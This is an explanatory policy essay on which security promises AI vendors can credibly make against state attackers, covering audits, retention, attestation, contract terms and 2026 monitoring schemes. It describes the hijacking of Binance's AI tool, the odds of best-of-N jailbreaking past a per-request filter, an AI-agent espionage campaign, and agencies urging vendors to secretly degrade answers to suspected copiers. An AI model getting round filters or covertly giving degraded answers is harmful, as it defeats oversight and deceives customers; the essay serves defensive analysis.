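In the Binance theft, a state attacker turned an AI tool against its owner, although the tool was Binance's own and not an outside vendor's. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange in late October 2026. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism (2026) reported that, according to Binance's investigation, the attackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked the AI tool.

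AI's part in the theft may have been fairly small. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that only the hijacked tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI. Even so, a tool that a company trusts to act on its systems can be as useful to an intruder as a dishonest employee. The hackers were as patient as a state, but they were after money. A state can therefore target a business for its money, even if the business has no secrets that would interest an intelligence service.

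## Which security promises a vendor can credibly make

A business can't inspect most of its AI vendor's systems, so it has to decide which of the vendor's promises to rely on. Three questions help to test whether a promise is credible:

- Control: can the vendor keep the promise by its own efforts, whatever an attacker does?
- Discovery: could the customer or an auditor find out if the vendor broke it?
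- Cost: what would the vendor lose by breaking it?

A vendor cannot credibly promise that "no state will breach us", for three reasons. The state decides how hard to try, and RAND concluded in 2024 that ordinary commercial security could not keep a determined one out of a system connected to the internet. A competent spy leaves little evidence for a customer to find. The vendor would also lose little if it broke the promise, because its contracts limit what it has to pay. Vendors' lawyers therefore avoid making it. OpenAI refused to warrant that its services would be "secure" in an older edition of its *Business Terms*, and it says in its consumer privacy policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · Privacy Policy (ROW)* (2026), that it "cannot guarantee absolute security".

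Promises about the vendor's own conduct are more credible, because the vendor can decide how long to keep prompts, which tests to commission and how soon to tell customers about a breach.

### SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's security controls, under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its system and the controls it relies on, such as a quarterly review of who has access. For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also checks samples of records to see whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Every report must cover security, but the company chooses whether to include confidentiality and privacy, and it may leave out its suppliers' controls.

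ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certifier checks that the company identifies its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and reviews the results. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks in between. It shows that the company has a working process for managing risk, not that its systems can resist a particular attacker.

A vendor can credibly promise to keep its security audit reports up to date. Google promises in its *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* to maintain ISO 27001 certificates and renew its SOC 2 reports every year, and customers can ask to see them. But a state can break in without causing any of the failures an auditor looks for. It can bribe an administrator whose access was properly approved, or exploit a flaw so new that no fix was overdue. Auditors who check only a sample can also miss rare failures. If five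 of 1,000 access approvals were improper, an auditor who checked 25 at random would have about an 88 percent chance of missing all five.

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Under its traditional route, an independent assessor tests the service against 323 controls from SP 800-53 at the Moderate level, or 410 at High. A federal agency then reviews the evidence and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. After that, the vendor has to keep scanning for flaws and report the results every month. A newer route, FedRAMP 20x, relies more on automated evidence. Vendors have a strong reason to maintain their security because they can lose federal sales if it slips. However, the authorisation covers only the service that the assessor tested, and a business may be buying a different version.

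Microsoft's cloud had SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and FedRAMP authorisation in 2023, when a Chinese group used a stolen signing key to read State Department email. These assurances make careless security less likely, and so protect customers against many criminals, but they are weak evidence that a vendor can keep out a state.

### Zero data retention

A vendor controls what its own software stores, so zero data retention (ZDR) passes the test of control, apart from the usual exceptions for legal duties and suspected abuse. A customer can't easily discover a failure, because it can't see from outside whether the vendor has kept a copy of a prompt. Planting secrets in prompts, as Dragos did, is one of the few ways to catch a vendor that keeps text or lets it leak.

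How much zero data retention (ZDR) helps depends on how long the intruder stays. Suppose a vendor normally keeps prompts for *r* days, and an intruder who can read everything stays for *d* days. The intruder gets *r* + *d* days of prompts without ZDR and *d* days with it. If the vendor keeps prompts for 30 days, a one-day intrusion exposes 31 days of prompts without ZDR and one day with it. A year-long intrusion exposes 395 days without it and 365 with it, a difference of only 8 percent. ZDR therefore helps much less against a state that stays and reads prompts as they arrive than against a thief who copies the stored prompts and leaves.

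### Encryption keys that the customer holds

Some vendors let customers control the keys that encrypt their stored data. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes one such option, Enterprise Key Management. In the usual arrangement, the vendor encrypts each file with a data key and has the customer's key service encrypt the data key. To read the file later, the vendor's software needs the key service to decrypt the data key. The customer can refuse, which makes every stored copy unreadable, including copies in forgotten backups.

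The key service also keeps a log that the vendor can't edit. If the log shows thousands of requests on a day when the customer's staff hardly used the vendor's service, something is wrong. The log is only a rough record of key use, because vendors often keep unlocked keys in memory for a while to save time.

If stored data is encrypted with keys the customer controls, a state that stole disks or backups would get nothing useful. But the model needs readable text, so a state that took over the servers answering requests could read each prompt. It could also use the vendor's permission to request keys, or break into the customer's key service. A vendor can promise that the customer can lock the stored data, but not that the vendor can never read it.

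### Confidential computing with attestation

With confidential computing, the chip keeps data in an encrypted area of memory that the machine's owner can't ordinarily read. Attestation lets the customer check which software is running there before sending anything:

1. The chip loads the software into the protected memory and calculates its hash, or fingerprint.
2. The customer's software sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
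3. The chip signs a statement containing the hash, the random number and a new public encryption key. It signs with a key that the chip maker has certified as genuine.
4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a version it trusts. If they match, it encrypts the prompt so that only the software in the protected memory can read it.

Remote attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded particular software. Of the technical assurances, it is the one customers can best verify, because their own software can check every connection without taking the vendor's word. Someone still has to read the code to learn what the software does, so a hash of a secret program proves little. Apple publishes every software version for its Private Cloud Compute service in a public log, and its devices send data only to servers running a published version. This makes it much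 harder for an intruder, or Apple, to give one targeted customer a tampered version.

Attestation doesn't show that the software is free of flaws. The intruder at NEAR AI exploited one, and could have seen requests even in "confidential mode". People with physical access are another danger. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to read traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the keys that sign attestations, which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. A state could do this by recruiting a data-centre technician. It could also try to steal the chip maker's signing keys, which would undermine every customer's checks.

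### What the contracts promise about security

In their contracts, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft commit to security measures, not to results. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide the service "as is", while its *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) commits the company to "reasonable and appropriate" measures, including multi-factor login for every system that processes customer data, background checks on staff and yearly simulated attacks by hired testers. Customers agree in advance that the listed measures are appropriate to the risk, and Google's customers make a similar concession. These concessions could make it harder for customers to argue after a breach that the vendor should have done more.

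OpenAI promised in its May 2025 services agreement to comply with a separate list of security measures. Customers could leave if OpenAI materially weakened the measures, but had only five business days to give notice. The list (OpenAI, 2024) includes a yearly SOC 2 Type II audit, yearly penetration tests and a record of every request for access to stored production data. Such specific promises are easier to enforce than a promise of "reasonable" security, because an arbitrator can find out whether a test took place, while experts can disagree about what was reasonable.

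Microsoft (2026) issued the latest edition of its data protection addendum in November. The company has long promised "appropriate" technical and organisational measures in this document, much as Anthropic does. The Language Firm's *The Vendor Language Brief* (2026) quotes the notice clause from an earlier edition. OpenAI replaced its services agreement on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026), an automated analysis of the new text, indicates that the liability cap remains.

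| Vendor | Notice of a breach | Data that the notice clause covers | Most the vendor pays for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Within 48 hours" of becoming aware | Personal data | Fees for the previous 12 months, excluding indirect losses |
| OpenAI | "Without undue delay" | Personal data | Fees for the previous 12 months; under the May 2025 terms, these could include indirect losses if OpenAI broke its security measures |
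| Google Cloud | "Promptly and without undue delay" | All customer data | Fees for the previous 12 months |
| Microsoft | "Promptly and without undue delay" | All customer data | Fees for the previous 12 months, under its standard customer agreement |

These are standard terms, and a large customer may be able to negotiate better ones.

### Deadlines for breach notice

Anthropic is the only one of the four that sets a deadline in hours in its standard notice clause, but the clause covers only personal data, so the theft of a chip design containing none might not trigger the deadline. Anthropic also defines a breach as one of "Anthropic's security", which might exclude an intrusion at a supplier. OpenAI (2025) sets no deadline in hours but expressly includes data that its suppliers process.

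All four deadlines start when the vendor becomes aware of the breach, not when it happens. A 48-hour deadline would have meant little in the Ding case, because Google took 19 months to connect the log entries. Vendors and customers can also disagree about when awareness begins. Microsoft says its process for support and professional services starts when it declares that a personal data breach has occurred, which requires some investigation first.

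Microsoft's guidance on European data protection law sets a 72-hour timeline to notify customers of a breach, but makes an exception when Microsoft believes that notifying them would increase the risk to other customers. This exception is most likely to matter when the attacker is a state. If Microsoft warned thousands of customers before it had removed a spy from its systems, the spy would probably hear of it and hide. The exception is reasonable, but customers of a vendor under state attack may be among the last to learn of the attack.

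Vendors can give customers faster and broader notice of security incidents than they promise, judging by what they require of their own suppliers. The *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) requires contractors to report an incident affecting any of Anthropic's confidential information within 48 hours of discovery, "even if Contractor has not conclusively established the nature or extent" of it. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) require notice within 48 hours of any "actual or suspected" incident. A vendor with many customers has a harder task than a contractor with one because it must work out whose data the intruder reached, but it could still tell customers that it was investigating.

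A vendor can credibly promise to notify customers within a set time of learning about a breach, because it controls when it sends the notice and a later investigation can often establish when its staff first knew. That period never starts if a state's intrusion goes undetected.

### Audit rights

A right to audit lets the customer send its own inspector. Anthropic allows this once every 12 months, or sooner if there are signs of non-compliance. The two companies must agree on the scope and timing, and the customer usually pays. OpenAI and Google allow audits where data protection law requires them. OpenAI may offer a summary of existing audit reports instead, where the law permits, and Google may charge a fee and reject an unsuitable auditor.

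OpenAI asks for more when it is the customer. It requires suppliers to let it review relevant records and facilities, with reasonable notice, during the contract and for a year afterwards.

Vendors have good reasons to limit inspections. Thousands of separate audits would take up the security staff's time, and each inspector would learn something about the defences. A state could become a customer, or recruit a customer's auditor, to learn about them. An audit can still reveal broken promises about settings and records, such as a log the vendor promised to keep but didn't. But an auditor is unlikely to find a skilled intruder, because the audit covers only agreed systems on an agreed date.

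Customers also need to know which other companies will handle their data. PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026) reports that in May Microsoft cut its advance notice from six months to 30 days for new AI suppliers with access to customer data. Anthropic promises "reasonable" notice and gives customers 15 days to object. A month is enough time to object, but a large business may need longer to investigate a new supplier or move its work elsewhere.

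### Indemnities and liability caps

Suppose a business pays Anthropic $200,000 a year and loses $5 million when an intruder steals its files from Anthropic. Under the standard terms, it could recover at most $200,000, and only after showing that Anthropic had broken the contract or was otherwise legally responsible. Anthropic also won't pay for lost profits, lost business or lost data. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement excluded fewer kinds of loss and lifted the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms make no such exception, although the law may impose one. In 2025 California's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, but that is little help to a customer when the vendor was itself the victim of a theft.

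An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that other people bring. Anthropic's covers claims that its service infringes intellectual property, so it doesn't help a customer whose own clients sue over leaked files. Customers must in turn defend Anthropic against third-party claims related to "Inputs or other data provided by Customer", and the cap doesn't apply. Read literally, this could include a lawsuit against Anthropic by someone whose details were in a stolen prompt. The customer would be excused to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's breach of contract or violation of law. But if a state got past reasonable security, there might be no such breach or violation, and the customer could have to pay Anthropic's costs. An arbitrator might well read the clause more narrowly, but a customer would be wise to have it changed.

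OpenAI's May 2025 agreement contained a similar indemnity for claims related to customer content. It also excused both sides from liability for failures beyond their reasonable control, including "governmental action or acts of terrorism". OpenAI could try to argue that a foreign intelligence service's intrusion was governmental action. The customer would answer that the security measures were meant to protect against intruders.

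Anthropic's standard contract for its own contractors has no cap on liability for breaches of confidentiality, privacy or security. The difference from its customer terms partly reflects bargaining power, but a better reason is that a single intrusion can harm all of a vendor's customers at once. If 10,000 customers each lost $5 million, the total would be $50 billion, more than most vendors could pay. An unlimited promise to every customer would be less credible than a limited one, because the vendor might go bankrupt before honouring it. A higher cap for security failures, set at several times the annual fees, would give the vendor more to lose while keeping the promise affordable.

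### "We have found no evidence of access"

After an intrusion, vendors often announce that they have found no evidence that anyone accessed customer data. This statement may be true and still be weak evidence that no one did. Bayes' rule applies here as it did to silence about stolen weights.

Let *p* be the chance of a breach before hearing from the vendor, and *d* the chance that the vendor would detect a breach and report it. If the vendor reports nothing, the chance that a breach has happened anyway is

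*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*).

With a 10 percent prior chance and a vendor that would detect half of all breaches, this comes to 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3 percent. The right-hand column below uses a prior chance of 60 percent, which might suit a customer who knows that an intruder reached a neighbouring system.

| Chance that the vendor would detect and report a breach | Remaining chance, starting from 10% | Remaining chance, starting from 60% |
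|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 13.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 42.9% |
| 20% | 8.2% | 54.5% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 57.4% |
| 0% | 10.0% | 60.0% |

If a vendor has poor detection, its announcement that it found no evidence of access to customer data gives customers little reason to believe that no one accessed it. A vendor with no logs of who read the data would never find such evidence, and could make the same announcement after every breach.

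Vendors are also better at detecting some attackers than others. Suppose the original 10 percent consists of an 8 percent chance of a criminal breach and a 2 percent chance of a state breach, and that the vendor would detect 70 percent of criminal breaches but only 20 percent of state ones. If the vendor reports no breach, the chance of a criminal breach falls to about 2.6 percent, while the chance of a state breach falls only to 1.7 percent. The states' share of the risk therefore rises from one-fifth to two-fifths. A clean report should reassure a customer worried about stolen credit cards much more than one worried about espionage.

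A vendor can make an announcement of its investigation's findings more informative by telling customers which systems the investigators examined, whether an intruder could have altered the logs, and how far back the logs go. Anthropic requires contractors to keep access logs for at least 90 days. If a vendor's own logs went back only that far, an investigator would find no direct trace of an intruder who copied files 200 days ago.

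### Liability for overstated security

A false security claim can be illegal even if no one breaks in. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US law against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. The agency can also act against practices that deceive businesses, particularly small ones.

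In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. A subpoena is not a finding that a company broke the law, but an inquiry lets officials compare a company's public statements with its internal records, which customers can't do.

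The FTC's case against Zoom, the video-meeting company, shows what can happen when a regulator compares a vendor's security promises with its practice. Zoom had advertised "end-to-end" encryption, which means only the people in a meeting can decrypt its contents. The FTC alleged that Zoom held keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings. In a settlement that became final in February 2021, Zoom agreed to stop misrepresenting its security, to set up a security programme and to accept an outside assessment every two years. It paid no fine, and two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it gave customers no compensation.

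AI vendors could easily make a similar mistake. A vendor that advertises customer-held keys and says it "cannot read your data" would mislead customers if its servers decrypt every prompt. "Zero retention" would be misleading if a security log kept parts of the text for days. Vaguer boasts such as "industry-leading security" are safer for the vendor because the law tolerates some ordinary sales talk. A specific claim is worth more to customers partly because the vendor can be held liable if it is misleading.

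Customers can't sue under the FTC Act, but they can under some state laws, and Zoom paid $85 million to settle a class action over several privacy complaints, including its claims about encryption. Business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly given up the option to sue, because both companies' terms require individual arbitration and rule out class actions. Vendors still risk an FTC order, which can require outside assessments for 20 years and lead to penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation.

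### How much detail to disclose

Customers want specifics, but some specifics would help an attacker. A list of unpatched flaws would show where to break in. If a vendor published the volume of outgoing data that triggers its alarms, a thief could stay just below it. Naming the few administrators who can access customer data would show an intelligence service whom to recruit.

A vendor can safely publish other details, such as how long it stores prompts, when it decrypts them and what its attested software does. Cryptographers have long held that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the keys. If publishing a design would make it easy to break, the vendor should probably fix the design. Secrecy is easier to justify for alarm settings, staff names and flaws awaiting repair.

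An outside firm can review what the vendor can't publish. The reviewer signs a confidentiality agreement, examines the systems and restricted records, and gives customers a conclusion without the sensitive details. Penetration tests already work roughly this way, and Anthropic and OpenAI both offer customers summaries of theirs. Customers learn much more from such a summary if the reviewer also states what it asked to see and didn't get, how long it had, and whether it was allowed to imitate a state's methods, such as approaching staff.

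The customer then has to trust the reviewer, whom the vendor usually chooses and pays. A reviewer who wants to be hired again may soften the report's language. Customers can reduce this problem by asking for a reviewer whom they helped choose and who is free to publish disagreements with the vendor. The full report also describes the vendor's weaknesses, which makes the reviewer a target. That is a reason to keep the report on the vendor's own systems and let the reviewer read it there.

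### Wording that a vendor could honestly sign

The wording below assumes a vendor that runs its own servers and offers ZDR. Anthropic and OpenAI already impose the 48-hour deadline on their suppliers. A cap of five times the annual fees would let the customer in the earlier example recover up to $1 million, which is only a fifth of its loss but five times what the standard terms allow.

> 1. We maintain the security controls in Schedule A, which we chose to resist criminal groups and individual dishonest employees. We do not promise that they will stop an intelligence service that targets us or you.
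> 2. We do not store your prompts or our answers after we answer, except in the cases listed in Schedule B.
> 3. Our servers must decrypt your text to answer you. Anyone who takes control of those servers could read it.
> 4. We will notify you within 48 hours of first having reason to suspect unauthorised access to your data, personal or not, on our systems or our suppliers'. We will delay only if the law or a written government order requires it.
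> 5. If we tell you that we found no evidence of access, we will also tell you which systems we examined, what period our logs cover, and whether an intruder could have avoided or altered them.
> 6. Every year, an independent firm will test the systems that handle your data and send you its own summary, including a list of anything we refused to show it.
> 7. If we break any of these promises, we will pay your resulting losses, including the cost of investigating and of notifying the people affected, up to five times your annual fees. You do not have to compensate us for claims that arise from an intrusion into our systems or our suppliers'.

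## When protective measures change the service customers bought

To catch people copying or misusing its models, a vendor needs a record of what its users did, but it promises customers with zero data retention (ZDR) that it will keep no such record. Anthropic and OpenAI ran into this conflict in 2026, and their solutions are only a few months old. Vendors can also protect a model by giving suspected copiers worse answers, checking users' identity or blocking whole countries. These measures also burden honest customers. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreigners.

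### Why vendors want a memory

A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests will miss an attack spread over many requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from the company's own security team, but together they look like preparation for a break-in.

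Another example is "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request. If the filter checks each request without considering earlier ones, and each variation has a 1 percent chance of getting past it, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

Anthropic's older zero data retention (ZDR) terms made exceptions for legal duties and for fighting misuse, and they let the company keep the results of its safety classifiers, which judge whether a request is harmful. These results can't replace the text itself. If a classifier judged every step of an attack harmless, Anthropic would have only those judgments and no text to check them against.

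### The 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, to approved organisations. Both came with a new rule, set out in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic or the cloud company hosting the model would store all prompts and outputs for 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), the rule overrode agreements that customers had already negotiated, and they could not opt out.

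Customers could keep ZDR if they stayed with older Claude models, so in a sense Anthropic had only attached a condition to a new product. But businesses buy access to a vendor's models partly to get newer ones as they are released, and a ZDR agreement that excludes every new leading model loses its value within a year or so.

By default, nobody at Anthropic could read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers could read it in some cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each time they did. Anthropic would delete the text after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it. Anthropic decides what to flag and could keep flagged text for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

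Many customers refused these terms. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms found them hard to adopt. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models' reasoning with questions it keeps private, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions.

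Some of these customers had obligations to other people. A bank that lets a new company store its clients' data may have to tell the clients, amend contracts and check that company's security. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers only personal data and allows storage for a legitimate purpose and a limited time, so Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates it is too sweeping. But a European customer would still have had to justify the new storage.

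Thieves can also steal stored text, and courts can demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* describes how the court in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI made the company keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect ZDR customers because the company had never kept their data.

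Anthropic defended the rule by arguing that the worst attacks, such as state espionage and data extortion, are visible only across many requests. In a September report, it described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Customers also benefit from this monitoring, because a change in account activity is often the only sign that someone is using a stolen API key.

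### Anthropic's change of course

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called the rule essential but predicted that it would be unpopular and could hurt the company's business, "especially if competitors do not follow". The following week, on 19 August, OpenAI previewed a monitoring system that it said was compatible with ZDR.

On 1 September Anthropic announced a system of its own, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), and said that eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with ZDR until EFS was ready. For those customers, Anthropic accepted for a few months a risk that it had just called essential to guard against. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the exemption mainly to customers' internal business applications, keeps the filters that check each request, and lets Anthropic withdraw the exemption. Established companies that use a model internally are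 also less likely to attack anyone with it than a stranger with a new account. Even so, the speed of the change suggests that customers and a competitor influenced the rule more than any new evidence about attacks did.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

EFS keeps the 30 days of records but moves them to the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describe the process:

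1. The model answers a request. The system puts the prompt and the answer in storage that the customer controls, and Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copy.
2. The customer encrypts the records with its own keys, decides who may open them, and logs every access.
3. Automated software reads a rolling window of these records. It looks for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents exceeding their users' intentions.
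4. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it writes a "Safety Case", an alert that contains neither prompts nor answers.
5. The customer's security team collects the alert and investigates. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't read the conversations.

A customer that wants its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review has to choose each option separately. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company to store and move the data. This should be cheap for text. At ordinary cloud prices, storing a million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each would cost less than a dollar a month. The larger expense is staff who can investigate alerts.

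Kovacs (2026) reported on 24 November in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS had entered public beta. Eligible customers can use it directly with Anthropic or through Amazon and Google, and support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google's own deployments, the cloud company runs the monitoring and keeps the data in its own environment.

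Moving the records protects customers against a thief who copies a vendor's storage. It gives less protection against a state that takes over the monitoring software, which has to decrypt the records to read them. An attacker who controlled that software might be able to read the last 30 days of many customers' prompts through a connection they had all approved. Each customer could withdraw the keys, but only after noticing unusual reads in its access log. A customer with true ZDR doesn't face this risk because it has no such records.

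Alerting the customer makes sense when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen key. If the customer were a shell company set up to copy the model, the alert would go to the copier and be useless. EFS therefore depends on Anthropic's judgement of who is eligible, and Anthropic still needs other ways to find copiers.

### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing (PSP). The consultancy Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* adds details from the technical guide. When a classifier refers a prompt and answer for further checks, or a sampling rule selects them, the system encrypts them and writes them to the customer's own storage, where the customer must keep them for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of the records but no copies, and if the customer manages its own keys, OpenAI's key alone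 can't decrypt the records.

| | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's PSP |
|---|---|---|
| Records kept | A rolling window of all traffic | Exchanges that a classifier refers, plus a sample |
| Where | The customer's cloud account, if it chooses this | The customer's cloud account under ZDR |
| Who learns of an alert | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity |
| Availability | Public beta since November 2026 | In phases since 22 September 2026 |

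PSP stores less text, so a thief would find less. But it could miss an attack if the classifier didn't flag the early steps and the sample didn't include them. OpenAI can use the category and severity of an alert to decide whether to act against an account. The customer may have to hand over some of its text to show that OpenAI was wrong.

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that PSP and Anthropic's original rule differ in who holds the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case evidence and the vendor to keep the alert. He also pointed out that a system must retain some information to detect behaviour over time, and that the work of investigating moves to the customer.

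OpenAI reserves the right, with advance written notice, to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers. It would then store their text encrypted on its own systems, with no human review unless the law required it. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it may also let staff read the text that its classifiers flag. An OpenAI customer could therefore lose ZDR without other customers hearing of it, whereas Anthropic announced one rule for everyone.

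*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that "our staff can't see your data" is a narrower promise than "our systems can't see it". As of early September, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its design or disclosed the criteria its software uses to judge an activity unsafe. Neither had addressed whether a court could obtain records on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company. Customers can check part of the design themselves, because the access logs for their own storage should show how often the monitoring software reads the records.

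### Secretly worse answers

Customers can at least read the storage rules, but in their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended secretly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, notes that the agencies meant this for requests that a vendor is highly confident are malicious.

The agencies have a good reason for secrecy. A copier who sees that a vendor has blocked an account moves to another account, while a copier who doesn't notice that the answers have been altered keeps paying for poor training data. However, the agencies also report that Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so professional copiers may be better than ordinary businesses at noticing altered answers.

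Suppose a vendor has 10 million accounts and 24,000 of them belong to copiers. That is the number of fraudulent accounts Anthropic reported in February; the other figures here are invented. The vendor's detector catches 19,200 of those accounts, or 80 percent. The number of honest customers it also catches depends on its false-positive rate, the share of honest accounts it wrongly flags.

| False-positive rate | Honest accounts with altered answers | Honest share of all altered accounts |
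|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,760 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 9,976 | 34% |
| 0.01% | 998 | 5% |

Even a detector that correctly classifies 99.9 percent of honest accounts would give worse answers to nearly 10,000 of them. The great majority of affected accounts would belong to copiers only if "high confidence" meant accuracy close to that in the bottom row.

Secrecy also makes these mistakes hard to correct. If a vendor closes a business's account by mistake, the business will complain the same day, and the vendor can fix the error and learn from it. If the vendor instead gives the business slightly worse answers, the business will probably blame the model or its own prompts. Since few victims complain, the vendor may come to believe that its detector makes few mistakes.

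A customer could test for altered answers, but the test would take many questions. Suppose the model normally gets 90 percent of a company's test questions right, and the alteration reduces this to 85 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the company would need to put about 680 questions to the suspect account and another 680 to an unaffected one. Copiers also send hundreds of difficult questions with checkable answers, so the test might attract suspicion.

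The damage depends on what the vendor alters. If it shortens the explanation but leaves the conclusion correct, a copier loses useful training data and an honest customer loses little. If it introduces errors, an honest customer could put a flawed calculation into a loan decision or faulty code into a hospital's software. A vendor could credibly promise never to give a wrong answer on purpose, because it controls its own countermeasures. It could also disclose in its terms that it may withhold reasoning from suspected copiers, without naming the accounts.

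Without such disclosure, any promise about quality becomes doubtful. Anthropic provides its service "as is", so a customer might have no contractual claim over a bad answer. But a vendor that charges full price for a named model while deliberately making its answers worse could be accused of deceptive practice, especially if the customer had done nothing wrong.

Anthropic is open about how it handles one kind of suspicious request. When a request to Fable 5 touches on risky areas of cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead, and Anthropic tells the user. According to Forrester, Anthropic said this happens in under 5 percent of sessions and accepted that the switch would sometimes affect harmless requests. Even a little under 5 percent is a lot, but a chemist who knows that a weaker model has answered can rephrase the question or ask elsewhere.

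In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the amount of data that copiers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. A reduction that large makes such defences worth some inconvenience. But the figure covers only the effect on copiers, so a vendor should also measure and publish how often honest customers get worse service.

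### Identity checks and regional blocks

Checking who is behind an account would let a vendor rely less on guesses from behaviour. Willing (2026) writes in *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* that frontier AI systems have almost no identity infrastructure around them. Vendors know who pays them but often not who types the prompts. One API key may serve an application with thousands of users, none of whom has an account with the vendor.

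Ordinary customers would tolerate identity checks, as they do at a bank. The checks would hinder professional resellers less than the vendor might hope, because resellers already use false identities. The checks also create new records that an intelligence service would want to steal, since they link the passports of a frontier model's users to their employers and prompts. A vendor can reduce this risk if a specialist company checks the documents and the vendor keeps only the result.

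Regional blocks can also shut out honest users. Blocking by internet address cuts off an American consultant visiting Shanghai, but someone there who wants to copy the model can get around the block by renting a server in California. A vendor can also block by ownership. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies more than 50 percent owned by firms from countries it doesn't support, such as China. A German manufacturer could therefore lose Claude because a Chinese group bought it, even if its staff, offices and work stayed the same. A company considering a sale should check its AI contracts as well as its loan agreements.

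### The export control order of 12 June 2026

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for anyone who was not a US national. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States. Anthropic announced on 12 June that it was disabling both models, and it did so for all customers.

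The most likely reason Anthropic cut off Americans too is that it could not tell them apart from everyone else. A payment card shows roughly where a customer banks, but not the citizenship of each employee. Mistakes could also have had serious consequences, because a wilful violation of American export control law can bring up to 20 years in prison. Disabling the models was the only way Anthropic could be certain of complying.

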